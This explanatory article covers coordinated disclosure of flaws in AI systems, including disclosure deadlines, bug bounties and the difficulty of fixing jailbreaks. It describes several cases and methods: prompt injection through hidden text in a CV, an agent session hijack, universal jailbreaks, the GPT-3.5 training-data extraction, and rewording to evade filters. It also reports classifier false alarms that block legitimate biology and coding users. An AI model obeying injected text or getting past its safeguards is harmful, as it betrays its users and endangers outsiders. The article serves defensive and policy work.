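# Reporting flaws in AI systems: coordinated disclosure, bug bounties and promised fixes that do not arrive

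## What is coordinated disclosure, and what counts as a flaw in an AI system?

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means reporting a weakness privately to those who can repair it and publishing it later, at an agreed time or after a deadline. The practice developed around conventional software. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has handled such cases since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to CVD* describes the work as gathering information from the people who find vulnerabilities, sharing it with the parties concerned, and telling the public that a vulnerability exists and what to do about it.

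Developers of AI models now receive similar reports. Some describe ordinary programming errors in an AI product. Others describe a model's behaviour, such as a chat model giving instructions that its safeguards should withhold, or an assistant following instructions in a stranger's text instead of its user's. Disclosure as software companies practise it relies on definite repairs that someone can ship, install and check. Repairs for many flaws in AI models are less definite, so a developer can announce a fix in good faith while the flaw remains.

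The finder, who discovers the flaw and usually also reports it, wants it fixed. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that finders also tend to want a reporting channel they can trust, public credit, clear limits on what they may publish, and open grading of their work. Both write from the finder's side. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. The developer, the company that makes or runs the AI system, wants to hear of the flaw before attackers do and to have time to work on it. It also wants to protect its reputation, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave think gives it a reason to understate how serious a report is. Some cases also involve a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a third party that passes the report to every affected company and helps settle disputes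 over timing.

Users are usually the last to learn about a flaw, and their interests conflict. According to CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, people deserve to know about flaws in the products they use and how the vendor handles them, but publishing a flaw before there is a remedy exposes them to attack.

### One report from discovery to publication

In an invented case, Hanne, a doctoral student in chemistry, discovers that a certain series of messages makes a chat model give laboratory help that its safeguards should block. The model runs on the developer's own servers. She repeats the test often enough to be sure, saves the conversations, and tells nobody.

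She then writes a private report. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, recommend that the report identify the system, give the times of the tests, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy the behaviour violates. They also ask for a measure of how often the bad output appears, since a model may refuse a request several times and then grant it. Hanne writes that 14 of her 20 attempts succeeded. She also gives the model's version and says she reached it through the website. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared twelve reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that fixing a flaw depends on knowing the model's version, how the user reached it and the user's location, but most of the forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box.

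The developer acknowledges the report and gives it a case number. Hanne and the developer agree on an embargo, a period in which neither will publish.

Staff then triage the report by reproducing the behaviour, checking whether somebody has already reported it, and deciding how urgent it is relative to the rest of the queue. Engineers then work on a fix, which for conventional software usually means correcting code. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that fixing a model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture, or redefining what it is for.

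When the developer says the fix is in place, Hanne runs her twenty attempts again, and the model refuses every time. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* gives the reporter only one task during the repair, confirming that the fix works. On the agreed date, Hanne and the developer publish an account of the flaw's effect, the versions it affected and the repair, but leave out the messages.

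CERT/CC adds one more stage, deployment, in which the people who run the software install the patch. Hanne's case has no such stage, because the developer runs the model and the change reaches every user at once. This is convenient, but it also means that no user has an old copy to compare with the new one, and Hanne can test only the version the developer is serving that day.

### The alternatives to coordination

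Hanne could have gone public instead. CERT/CC staff write in *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* that this can be a valid choice, and that they know of no requirement for finders to report to the affected vendor at all.

Immediate full publication, or "full disclosure", means releasing all the details of a flaw at once, usually with working attack code and sometimes without warning the vendor. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* presents the reasoning of its defenders, who argue that customers then know the full extent of the problem, can defend themselves and can demand action, while other researchers can check the claim. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reject this route for powerful jailbreaks because anyone who reads the post can use the method until the developer blocks it. Many jailbreaks still end up on social media. Longpre and colleagues partly blame the developers' own reporting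 channels, which even experienced researchers struggle to find.

A finder can also stay permanently silent, by choice or because a non-disclosure agreement requires it. Some hope that attackers will never find a flaw nobody mentions, but someone else can discover it independently. Nobody can say how often such flaws escape attackers' notice, because the cases are hidden by definition.

Someone who finds a flaw can also sell it to a buyer who wants to use it and therefore has good reason to keep the developer from learning about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's worry that, without legitimate and well-paid reporting channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on a black market.

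### Three kinds of AI flaw

An AI product is software, so it can have conventional security holes. For example, a mistake in a chat service's login system might let one customer read another's conversations. The developer can fix the code, but until it does, customers can protect themselves only by keeping sensitive material out of the service or by leaving it.

Attackers can combine such holes with weaknesses specific to AI models. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Under certain conditions, they allowed an attacker to control the user's session remotely and impersonate the user. CAISI combined conventional flaws with a technique that hijacked the agent itself, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed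 fixes within one business day.

Prompt injection is a flaw in the model itself. Someone hides instructions in material the model will read, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate's CV contains invisible text telling the model to approve it. The recruiter gets a worthless score, and the honest candidates lose out. If the model can also send email or move files, the damage extends to whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

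David C's title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, which helps explain why prompt injection is so hard to fix. In SQL injection, an old attack on websites, a visitor types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Programmers can now prevent this completely by marking the visitor's text as data, so that the database never treats it as a command. A language model has no such boundary between data and commands. It receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. A company that builds a product on a model can still limit the harm by ensuring that, while the model reads a stranger's email, it can do no more than the stranger could. Users who control their own settings can limit some of the harm themselves by refusing the assistant access to their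 accounts.

A jailbreak, such as Hanne's, is an input or series of inputs that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to block. A single jailbreak works only for a narrow set of requests, while a universal one works across a wide range of forbidden requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that universal jailbreaks still affected the most advanced models, and research by one of the pair found tens to hundreds of them in two of four frontier models. A jailbreak that works on one developer's model may well work on another's.

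The user of a jailbroken model is the attacker, or at least has the attacker's powers. The people at risk are outsiders who might be harmed by a weapon or cyberattack that the model helped with. They may never have used the product, so they can't protect themselves by closing an account or installing an update. If the developer hosts the model, only the developer can repair its safeguards.

### Vulnerability, hazard, incident, and why "flaw"

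The term "flaw" covers incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a violation of policy. They define hazards and vulnerabilities in nearly the same words, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but safety engineers use the first term and security professionals the second. In practice, the dividing line is intent. Users of FLARE-AI, the reporting tool the paper is named after, answer early questions about whether the problem has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. For example, a model's tendency to give parents wrong drug doses is a hazard, while a login error that lets a thief into accounts is a vulnerability. If a thief gets in, there is also an incident.

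In 2024, Cattell and colleagues argued for the wider word "flaw". They were criticising the definition behind CVE, the catalogue in which the software industry numbers its known vulnerabilities. CVE requires a weakness that somebody can exploit, with a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability (roughly, who can read a system's data, who can alter it, and whether the system runs). Hanne's jailbreak doesn't fit that definition well, because it leaks no secrets, changes no records and leaves the service running. They propose defining a flaw as any unexpected model behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". In one of their examples, which involves no attacker, an auditor certifies a model as unbiased, and it later proves to be biased against a group the auditor never examined. The people in that group need to know, and the developer needs a chance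 to correct the bias, just as with a security hole.

Another reason is that everyone expects models to make mistakes. One bad email getting past a spam filter is not worth reporting, and a thousand may call for no more than fresh training data, but a repeatable method of getting past the filter is worth reporting. Some outputs, however, are unacceptable even once. Conventional software rarely raises this difficulty, because a program usually either has a vulnerability or does not.

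The strength of the case depends partly on which definition of "vulnerability" one uses. CERT/CC's is broader than CVE's and covers any condition or behaviour that allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". A jailbreak fits it easily if the developer's safeguards count as security policy, but bias and falsehood still do not, and these are a large part of what goes wrong in public. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) compared AI vendors' disclosure policies with 319 public incidents from 2011 to 2024. The policies concentrated on technical matters such as authentication, data leakage and prompt injection. The matching incident categories made up 29 per cent of the total and breaches of privacy another 11 per cent, while discrimination and toxic content alone made up 26 per cent. The tally probably makes the argument look somewhat stronger than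 it is, because it leaves out security holes that vendors closed before anyone was harmed.

The broader term "flaw" has drawbacks. Cattell and colleagues measure flaws against the developer's stated purpose, so fewer problems count as flaws when the developer states that purpose narrowly or vaguely. They acknowledge this and propose fuller documentation and an independent panel for disputes. Longpre and colleagues avoid part of the problem by counting violations of implicit policies as well as written ones. A broader definition also means more reports to sort. The NCSC and AISI warned in a joint post, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, that triage could become a heavy burden even for schemes limited to safeguard bypasses.

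### How a fix can go undelivered

Suppose Hanne's developer accepts her report and promises a fix, but the agreed date passes with nothing changed. The delay alone proves little, and CERT/CC prefers a late but well-tested patch to a hasty one that causes new problems. It advises finders to consider whether the developer is cooperating and making progress, and sees no need to wait indefinitely for one that is not.

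A fix can also be incomplete. It might block Hanne's exact messages but not a paraphrase, or protect the website but not the interface that other companies use. Such changes are mitigations, which make a flaw harder to exploit without removing its cause. David C warns against relying on filters for known bad phrases because an attacker can endlessly reword an attack.

A fix that works in one version of a model may also fail in the next, because developers continually retrain and replace their models. Cattell and colleagues note that users of a hosted model generally cannot see which version they are using, so the failure may go unnoticed until somebody happens to repeat the old test.

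Sometimes the developer declares the flaw resolved when the finder can still reproduce it. This is partly because a company can close a report without fixing anything, and under the standard terms of HackerOne, a platform that runs reporting schemes for companies, the parties discuss disclosure once a report is "fixed or closed". The two sides can also disagree honestly because of chance. Suppose the fix has cut the success rate of Hanne's jailbreak from 70 per cent to 5. Her clean retest would then have been luck. If each attempt is independent, the probability that twenty in a row all fail is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, and she would need 59 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the jailbreak work at least once.

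Finally, the developer may refuse to fix the behaviour because it does not consider it a flaw or does not think a fix is worth the effort. Not responding can amount to a refusal. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the company now called SpaceXAI and received only an automated reply. Once a vendor has reviewed a report and declined to act, CERT/CC considers the finder's implied obligation to the vendor over, and the finder may publish or turn to a coordinator. Publishing a flaw in conventional software at least lets users defend themselves. If Hanne published her messages, an attacker could use them the same afternoon, while the people in danger could not use them to protect themselves.

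## How do deadlines work for software vendors?

A finder who reports a flaw privately must decide how long to wait for the fix. In conventional software, several organisations that pass on reports now wait a fixed number of days. They settled on those numbers after a long dispute with vendors over who should control publication.

### How the dispute led to deadlines

CERT/CC began work in 1988, after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted much of the early internet. Until 2000 it did not publish flaws that vendors had left unfixed, according to a press report on the Information Security News mailing list. A vendor could therefore keep a flaw secret indefinitely by not fixing it. Some well-known finders, by contrast, gave companies only a few hours' notice before publishing a way to exploit the flaw.

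CERT/CC (2000) then took a middle course, announcing that from 9 October of that year it would publish flaws 45 days after they were reported, whether or not the vendor had a patch. The rule is still in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, along with the reasons for it. CERT/CC reasons that people who find flaws and see no responsible way to publish them often feel they have to go public themselves to force the vendor to act. It considers the 45-day limit already hard for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter one would help.

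Some researchers also objected to helping vendors for free. As Microsoft and other vendors pressed finders to coordinate with them, three well-known researchers started a campaign called "No More Free Bugs". eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* credits schemes such as the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys flaws from finders and reports them to vendors, with making payment more acceptable. When ZDI first gave vendors a deadline, of six months, about 120 of the flaws it had reported were still unfixed, some after three years, according to CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline*. ZDI later shortened the deadline to 120 days.

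Google's researchers had a similar experience when they let vendors choose the date for more than a decade. Google Project Zero (2019) describes the results as not "particularly compelling". Many fixes took over six months and some never came. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products, uses a 90-day limit instead. It uses the term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" only for the older practice, in which the vendor always sets the timetable, while CERT/CC uses it for a process that can include a deadline.

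Two international standards describe how vendors handle reported flaws. ISO/IEC 30111 (2013) covers investigating and repairing them, and ISO/IEC 29147 (2014) covers receiving reports and publishing advisories. Ruohonen, Hyrynsalmi and Leppänen studied direct reporting to software producers and found that some vendors in the early 2010s still did not want to deal with people who found flaws. They thought this reluctance had probably continued since.

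### The limits in force

The table compares CERT/CC's policy with Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* and the Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy*.

| | CERT/CC | Google Project Zero | Zero Day Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard limit | 45 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| Extra time | Negotiable; longer if the fix means changing a standard or the core of an operating system | Up to 14 days, if the vendor commits to a fix within them | Rare, at ZDI's sole discretion |
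| Flaw already under attack | Usually sooner, with no set number of days | 7 days, plus up to 3 | No separate limit for a first patch |
| What comes out if there is no fix | A public note, with the vendor's own statement if it sends one | The full technical report | A limited advisory with advice on protection |

The "30" in Project Zero's 90+30 policy is the number of days users have to install a patch before the team publishes details of the flaw. If a vendor ships a fix on day 47, Project Zero publishes on day 77. In 2020, the team tried holding every report for the full 90 days, however early the fix came (Security Magazine). Users had 80 days to update if the vendor finished on day 10, but only one day if it finished on day 89. Under the rule that replaced it, users have 30 days after the fix in both cases (Willis, 2021).

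Project Zero added the grace period in response to vendors' complaints. One company's monthly update had been due two days after its deadline, and Project Zero agreed that it made little sense to publish the details just before the fix came out. It grants the extra 14 days only if the vendor has committed to releasing a fix within that time. Otherwise, it publishes the details on day 90.

Vendors get less time when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, because secrecy no longer protects users from those attackers. Google had recommended 60 days for critical flaws before it set a seven-day deadline for those under active attack. Dark Reading's *Google Sets New 'Aggressive' 7-Day Deadline For Vendors To Reveal Or Fix* describes the change as a dramatic narrowing. CERT/CC has no fixed deadline for such cases, but it warns vendors that significant evidence of exploitation may lead to earlier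 publication. It also accepts breaking an agreed publication date when a vendor stops responding, acts in bad faith or denies that the flaw exists.

By Project Zero's count, Google had extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processor design that remained under embargo for 216 days. Four of the others were for flaws in Samsung's Exynos modems.

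Vendors cannot prevent publication by ignoring or rejecting a report. ZDI may publish 15 business days after its first attempt at contact if it has tried all reasonable means of reaching the vendor, and it promises never to withhold a flaw because a vendor does not want to deal with it. If a vendor leaves a flaw unpatched, ZDI also plans to publish a summary of their exchanges. It sets separate time limits for faulty patches. When a vendor tells Project Zero that it will not issue a patch, the team publishes the report immediately, marks it "WontFix" and adds its own assessment of the vendor's answer. A vendor that has dismissed a serious flaw as harmless then has no grounds to object to publication, and Project Zero thinks the practice has made vendors triage its reports more carefully.

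### Announcing that a report exists

Until 2025, the public learned of a Project Zero report only when the details came out. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details, within about a week of telling the vendor. The trial covers every flaw the team has reported since 1 June 2025.

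The change was a response to a delay between companies. A chip maker may finish a patch and give it to a phone maker, which then takes months to build it into an update. The chip maker has met its deadline, but customers' phones are still vulnerable. Willis calls this the "upstream patch gap" and hopes that phone makers will press their suppliers sooner once they know a patch is coming. He also wants outsiders to be able to follow a fix from the first report to the user's device, and specifically mentions fixes that never arrive.

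In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) expresses mixed feelings about the change. Willis concedes that it may bring unwelcome attention to vendors that have nobody downstream to warn, since only they can fix the flaw. But he argues that such vendors are now a minority of those Project Zero reports to, and that one simple rule is fairer than several. He also thinks attackers gain little from learning that a large product contains a flaw, because every large product does.

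So far the trial has recorded fixes more reliably than their arrival on users' devices. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's tracking page listed 57 closed reports for the year, and for 46 of them the column for the first protected device read "Unknown". The gap can be measured in only a few cases. In one, the 2025 table lists a Samsung fix on 7 October and the first protected phone three weeks later.

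### One report, day by day

On 3 July 2026, Project Zero reported a flaw in Xclipse, a graphics processor, to Samsung Semiconductor. Under the trial, Project Zero would announce by about 10 July that the report existed. Samsung had no fix ready when the 90-day deadline arrived on 1 October.

Samsung qualified for the grace period if it had committed by then to finishing the fix by 15 October (day 104). It finished on 5 October (day 94). When a vendor fixes a flaw during the grace period, the technical details are published on day 120, which in this case was 31 October. Users therefore get less than the full 30 days between the fix and publication, and Samsung's users had 26.

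Project Zero had reported a second Xclipse flaw on 8 July. Samsung fixed it on the same day as the first, 5 October, which was only day 89 for this flaw. Because Samsung met the deadline by a day, users got the full 30 days before the details were due on 4 November.

If Samsung had offered no date for fixing the first flaw, Project Zero would have published the details on 1 October, before a patch existed. If attackers had already been using the flaw, the deadline would have been 10 July, or 13 July with the shorter grace period. Project Zero would have published on 9 August, day 37, if Samsung had fixed the flaw within those three extra days.

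### Do deadlines make vendors faster?

A vendor pays for a patch, while its customers bear much of the loss if there isn't one. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, built a mathematical model in which a planner acting for society chooses how long a flaw stays secret and the vendor then chooses when to release its patch. Left alone, the vendor usually releases the patch later than would be best for society, and the planner can improve the outcome by shortening the period of secrecy. The model also shows that more time does not always lead to a better patch when the vendor can choose the patch's quality as well as its release date, which bears on vendors' complaint that haste produces bad patches.

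Evidence from real patches is harder to interpret. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, to estimate how publication affects the time vendors take to patch. They concluded that disclosure made vendors 137 per cent more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe flaws and open-source products sooner. They were slower with flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, which may mean that a trusted intermediary speeds up patching independently of any threat to publish.

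The team later shared data covering 2001 to 2003, which the blog Shape of Code re-analysed in *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016). In a plain plot of the data, flaws that became public stayed unpatched longer than those only the vendor knew about, which contradicts the published result. The post suggests that finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fix those first. To account for this, it used a Cox model, a standard method for studying how long something takes to happen, and included severity, year and type of vendor as further factors. It concluded that privately reported flaws took about 35 per cent longer to be patched.

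That conclusion appears to be backwards. A Cox model estimates how likely a patch is to arrive on a given day if it has not arrived already, so a positive coefficient means a shorter wait. The blog's average coefficient for private reporting is positive, as are its coefficients for severity and open-source software, both of which Arora and colleagues associate with faster patching. On this reading, privately reported flaws were patched sooner on average, as in the plain plot. But for a flaw of average severity, the blog's formula predicts faster patches after private reports in 2001 and 2002 and slower ones in 2003. The model also fits poorly, with an R-squared of only 0.148 on a scale from 0 to 1.

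The data therefore only weakly support the claim that publication makes vendors fix flaws faster. Even a firm result would not show how well deadlines work, because Arora and colleagues estimated the effect of a flaw becoming public. A vendor with a 90-day deadline is working in private under the threat of publication, which might have a larger or smaller effect than publication itself.

Vendors also respond to one another. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) found that the number of vendors sharing a flaw influenced how long each took to patch it, even when they sold to different markets. One likely explanation is that the first vendor to release a patch reveals the flaw in the others' products, which acts much like an unannounced deadline for them.

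Project Zero has the most direct figures, because it has attached the same deadline to reports for years. At 29 July 2025 it had 2,131 reports with a 90-day deadline and had published 95 of those flaws without a patch, so vendors had met the deadline in 95.5 per cent of cases. Since the grace period began in February 2015, the figures are:

| Outcome, February 2015 to July 2025 | Reports | Share |
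|---|---|---|
| Fixed within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Fixed in the 14-day grace period | 238 | 12.4% |
| Published without a patch | 60 | 3.1% |
| Total | 1,927 | 100% |

These rates are high, and far better than Google remembers from the years without deadlines. But the share of reports fixed within 90 days barely rose after the grace period began. Subtracting the later reports from the total leaves 204 from before the grace period. Vendors fixed 169 of these (83 per cent) within 90 days, compared with 84.5 per cent of the later reports. Nearly all the fall in missed deadlines therefore comes from the extra 14 days, although the early group is small and may have contained harder cases.

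Project Zero also reports that one vendor responded 40 per cent faster over seven years and that another began issuing security updates twice as often. It does not name either company, and both might have improved anyway, because the whole industry was investing in faster updates. Every Project Zero report has a deadline, so the team has no comparable group of reports without one. It acknowledges that some vendors have prioritised its reports over others that had no deadline. Where that happened, part of the gain came from making other finders, and the users their reports would have protected, wait longer for fixes.

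Of the 57 reports closed in 2026, vendors fixed 54 within 90 days and the other three within 101. The median was 42 days. Another six reports were past their deadlines and still open on 3 November. Five of those concerned Google's own Android software or Pixel phones, including two that Project Zero had filed 231 days earlier. In 2025, three flaws in BigWave, a component of Pixel phones, took about 200 days each to fix. The deadline evidently has limited effect even within the company that sets it. Google got no extra secrecy, though, because the same rules apply to its products as to everyone else's.

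### Does publication arm attackers?

Microsoft long opposed deadlines for fixes, arguing that a vendor has to balance speed against quality and cannot do so on a fixed schedule. If the finder publishes the flaw at the deadline and the fix isn't ready, attackers get a description of a flaw that users cannot yet patch.

Some evidence supports this objection. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on flaws that finders disclosed in full with attacks on those they disclosed in a limited way. After full disclosure, attacks were more likely to start early, spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a study of 473 exploited flaws by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute. When exploit code came out before the patch, criminals got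 a head start, and companies did not treat the repair as any more urgent. However, the study covered only exploited flaws, so it leaves out any that finders published and attackers ignored.

Defenders of deadlines reply first that keeping a flaw secret often fails to keep it from attackers. Google (2015) argued that attackers invest considerably more in finding flaws than defenders do, so sophisticated attackers often already know about a flaw in a prominent product when Google finds it. Project Zero says only that this happens regularly enough to take into account.

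Project Zero also argues that a typical report gives attackers little help. Breaking into a modern phone or browser usually takes several flaws in sequence, and a typical report describes only one. An attacker with the skill to supply the rest could probably have managed without the report, or could use one of several other recent flaws instead. The team has observed no substantial difference in opportunistic attacks between flaws it publishes at a missed deadline and those it publishes after a patch. It also says that patches usually follow soon after a missed deadline, which keeps exposure short. It gives no figures for either observation.

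Project Zero also admits that the argument fails for some flaws. Attackers do wait for published flaws that take little further work to exploit, and for complete exploits they can reuse. A jailbreak is often closer to these than to a typical Project Zero report, so the team's argument is much weaker for jailbreaks.

A patch can also help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to work out what the vendor repaired. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that flaws with published patches attracted more attacks on average than either secret flaws or published flaws without a patch. When the analysis allowed for time, patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, while patching a secret one caused a spike that then died down. Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and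 fell rapidly afterwards.

From these results, publication seems to help attackers most when it includes full details and usable code, which is an argument for ZDI's limited advisory over Project Zero's full report when no patch exists. But attacks on secret flaws also increased while the vendor waited, which is an argument against waiting indefinitely to publish.

### What AI bug-finders do to deadlines

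The standard deadlines date from when finding a serious flaw took a skilled person days or weeks. AI tools can now also search code for flaws. Google DeepMind and Project Zero jointly run one such tool, Big Sleep, and in 2025 Google included Big Sleep's reports in the same early-announcement trial. This makes Google an AI developer that sets deadlines for other companies' repairs.

The first difficulty for a vendor is that each report has its own deadline, even when many arrive together. On 25 August 2026 Project Zero sent Apple 14 reports about the software that decodes images. All 14 had a deadline of 23 November, and by 3 November Apple had fixed four. Project Zero's tables list 39 reports for the last seven months of 2025 and 107 for 2026 up to 3 November, 56 of them since 25 August. The tables do not record how Project Zero found each flaw, so they do not show whether AI caused the increase.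 They do give an idea of how much work fast discovery creates for a single vendor, even when one careful team writes all the reports.

Apple has paid staff for this work, but many open-source projects depend on volunteers. The open-source projects in the 2026 table coped well. The maintainers of FreeType, a library for displaying fonts, fixed each of four flaws within four days, and the Linux kernel's maintainers took between 7 and 31 days. But they received only a few reports at a time, from a team that often suggests a patch and helps check it. A person with an AI tool can send a maintainer dozens of reports without checking any of them. Someone has to triage each one, so false reports take time away from the true ones.

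Deadlines may make it harder for vendors to decide which flaws to fix first. Project Zero encourages other finders to set deadlines, and expects vendors to rank flaws by impact in response. At present, a deadline can move a report up the queue because other reports lack one. If AI tools let thousands of finders attach a 90-day limit to every flaw they find, maintainers won't be able to use the limit to judge which flaw matters most.

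AI tools are also a reason to shorten embargoes, just as vendors with longer queues need more time. One of Project Zero's main reasons for setting a deadline was already that attackers could find the same flaw independently. When a tool has found a flaw in an afternoon, someone else with a similar tool may find it the same week. The 30 days for installing a patch also become riskier if AI helps attackers work out the flaw from the patch. The early announcements are riskier than they were too, since someone with a capable tool may need only the name of a product and a component to know where to search.

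## What does it mean to fix a jailbreak?

When a vendor patches a conventional program, Project Zero can examine the new code to see whether the error is gone. A model has no faulty line of code to check. Its developer can stop a jailbreak in several ways, but most leave the underlying weakness in place. A research team described this problem in 2023, after applying a 90-day deadline to a flaw in the model behind ChatGPT.

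### The GPT-3.5 leak

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes a flaw that made ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, reproduce its training data, the text it had learned from. On 11 July 2023, a member of the research team noticed that ChatGPT behaved oddly in response to a certain kind of prompt. On 31 July, the team compared the output with a public collection of internet text and found long passages that matched word for word. The paper reports that the team recovered more than ten thousand such passages for about $200. Some of the output contained real email addresses and phone numbers. The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later.

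Part of the flaw became public despite the embargo. Other people found the same behaviour independently in early August, before OpenAI had the report. At least one of them posted about it without realising that the text was training data.

SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reported that the attack no longer worked, but the finders did not regard the flaw as fixed. In *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, their account of the work, they distinguish between patching an exploit and fixing a vulnerability. An exploit is one way of using a vulnerability. For example, a website's firewall can stop one SQL injection attack by rejecting a particular database command, but the site will still execute others. OpenAI could likewise block the finders' prompt with a filter or train the model to refuse it. The vulnerability was that GPT-3.5 had memorised a good deal of its training data and that a prompt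 could push it out of its trained behaviour. Prompts that look nothing like the first might do the same.

Two years later, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) described two attacks that undid a model's safety training and recovered thousands of training examples. The paper shows that the weakness was not limited to one prompt, but it does not prove that OpenAI's repair failed, because one of the two attacks may be the 2023 attack.

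### The available repairs

The quickest repair is for the developer to write a rule that rejects the reported messages and others that resemble them. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, had a language model write such rules after seeing one example of each of several attacks. The rules cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind more than 15-fold, but were much less effective against altered versions. A narrow rule hardly affects honest users, but if the developer widens it to catch rewordings, it also blocks honest users who happen to write in a similar way.

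A classifier is a smaller model that reads requests, replies or both, and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The developer can retrain it without changing the main model, so an updated classifier can ship sooner than a retrained main model. It misses some attacks and blocks some harmless requests. Anthropic's first published system of this kind refused 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic, or about one request in 260. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that refused 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000. The paper also reports a rate of only 0.073 per cent for the system this one replaced, so much of the improvement came before the new design.

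Such averages don't show that false alarms affect some users more than others. Biologists are the people most likely to trigger a biology classifier. In *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, Anthropic says it expected many false alarms among legitimate biology users of Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026, and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. It sent their blocked requests to a less capable model. When Anthropic later repaired the same model's cybersecurity safeguards, the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5*.

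Anthropic also tried hiding some of Fable 5's safeguards from users. According to its explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces, attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic ship quickly with very few false alarms. The company then called this "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and made the safeguards visible. When safeguards are hidden, finders also cannot tell whether a changed answer is the result of a repair.

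Further training changes the model itself. Developers typically train it on thousands of requests that it should refuse, hoping it will learn to recognise similar ones. This takes longer because they must retrain the model, check that it still does everything else properly and release it again. It is hard to predict how well the training will work against new attacks. In *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025), a defence trained on some attacks cut the success rate of four types of attack that were not in its training set to below 10 per cent. But the benefit varied considerably with the attacks used in training, and the experiments used small models.

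Training a model to refuse more can also deprive honest users of help they need. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, which first appeared in The New York Times, describes a loophole the security company LayerX found in Anthropic's Claude that let a user direct the model to attack a computer network. Closing it might have stopped criminals, but also companies testing their own defences. The loophole was still open weeks after LayerX reported it.

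A developer can also ban users whose conversations show suspicious patterns over time, without changing the model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse. By the end, AISI could find universal jailbreaks only with sophisticated techniques, and its attempts set off many alarms. OpenAI had switched off bans for the testers, but an ordinary user would probably have been banned before finishing.

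Monitoring is therefore most useful against someone who develops a jailbreak by trial and error, because someone who copies a finished one and uses it once gives the developer much less to notice. Bans also come after the misuse has started. Anthropic used monitoring to discover that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were using Claude, but by then the hackers had tried to get into the systems of about 30 companies and government agencies. Companies are also wary of banning legitimate users, and a finder such as Hanne, the invented chemist who ran the same jailbreak 20 times, looks very much like an attacker.

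The last resort is to withdraw the model. Access to Fable 5 ended within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak that worked only for cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the shutdown to the US government. Withdrawal immediately stops the original attack and any rewordings of it, but every user loses the model, including the great majority who were doing nothing dangerous. It also doesn't fix the same weakness in other companies' models.

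### Copies and later versions

A developer cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. It can publish a repaired version, but an attacker can keep using the old one. Classifiers and account monitoring don't help either, because they run on the developer's servers and an attacker can run the model on their own computer.

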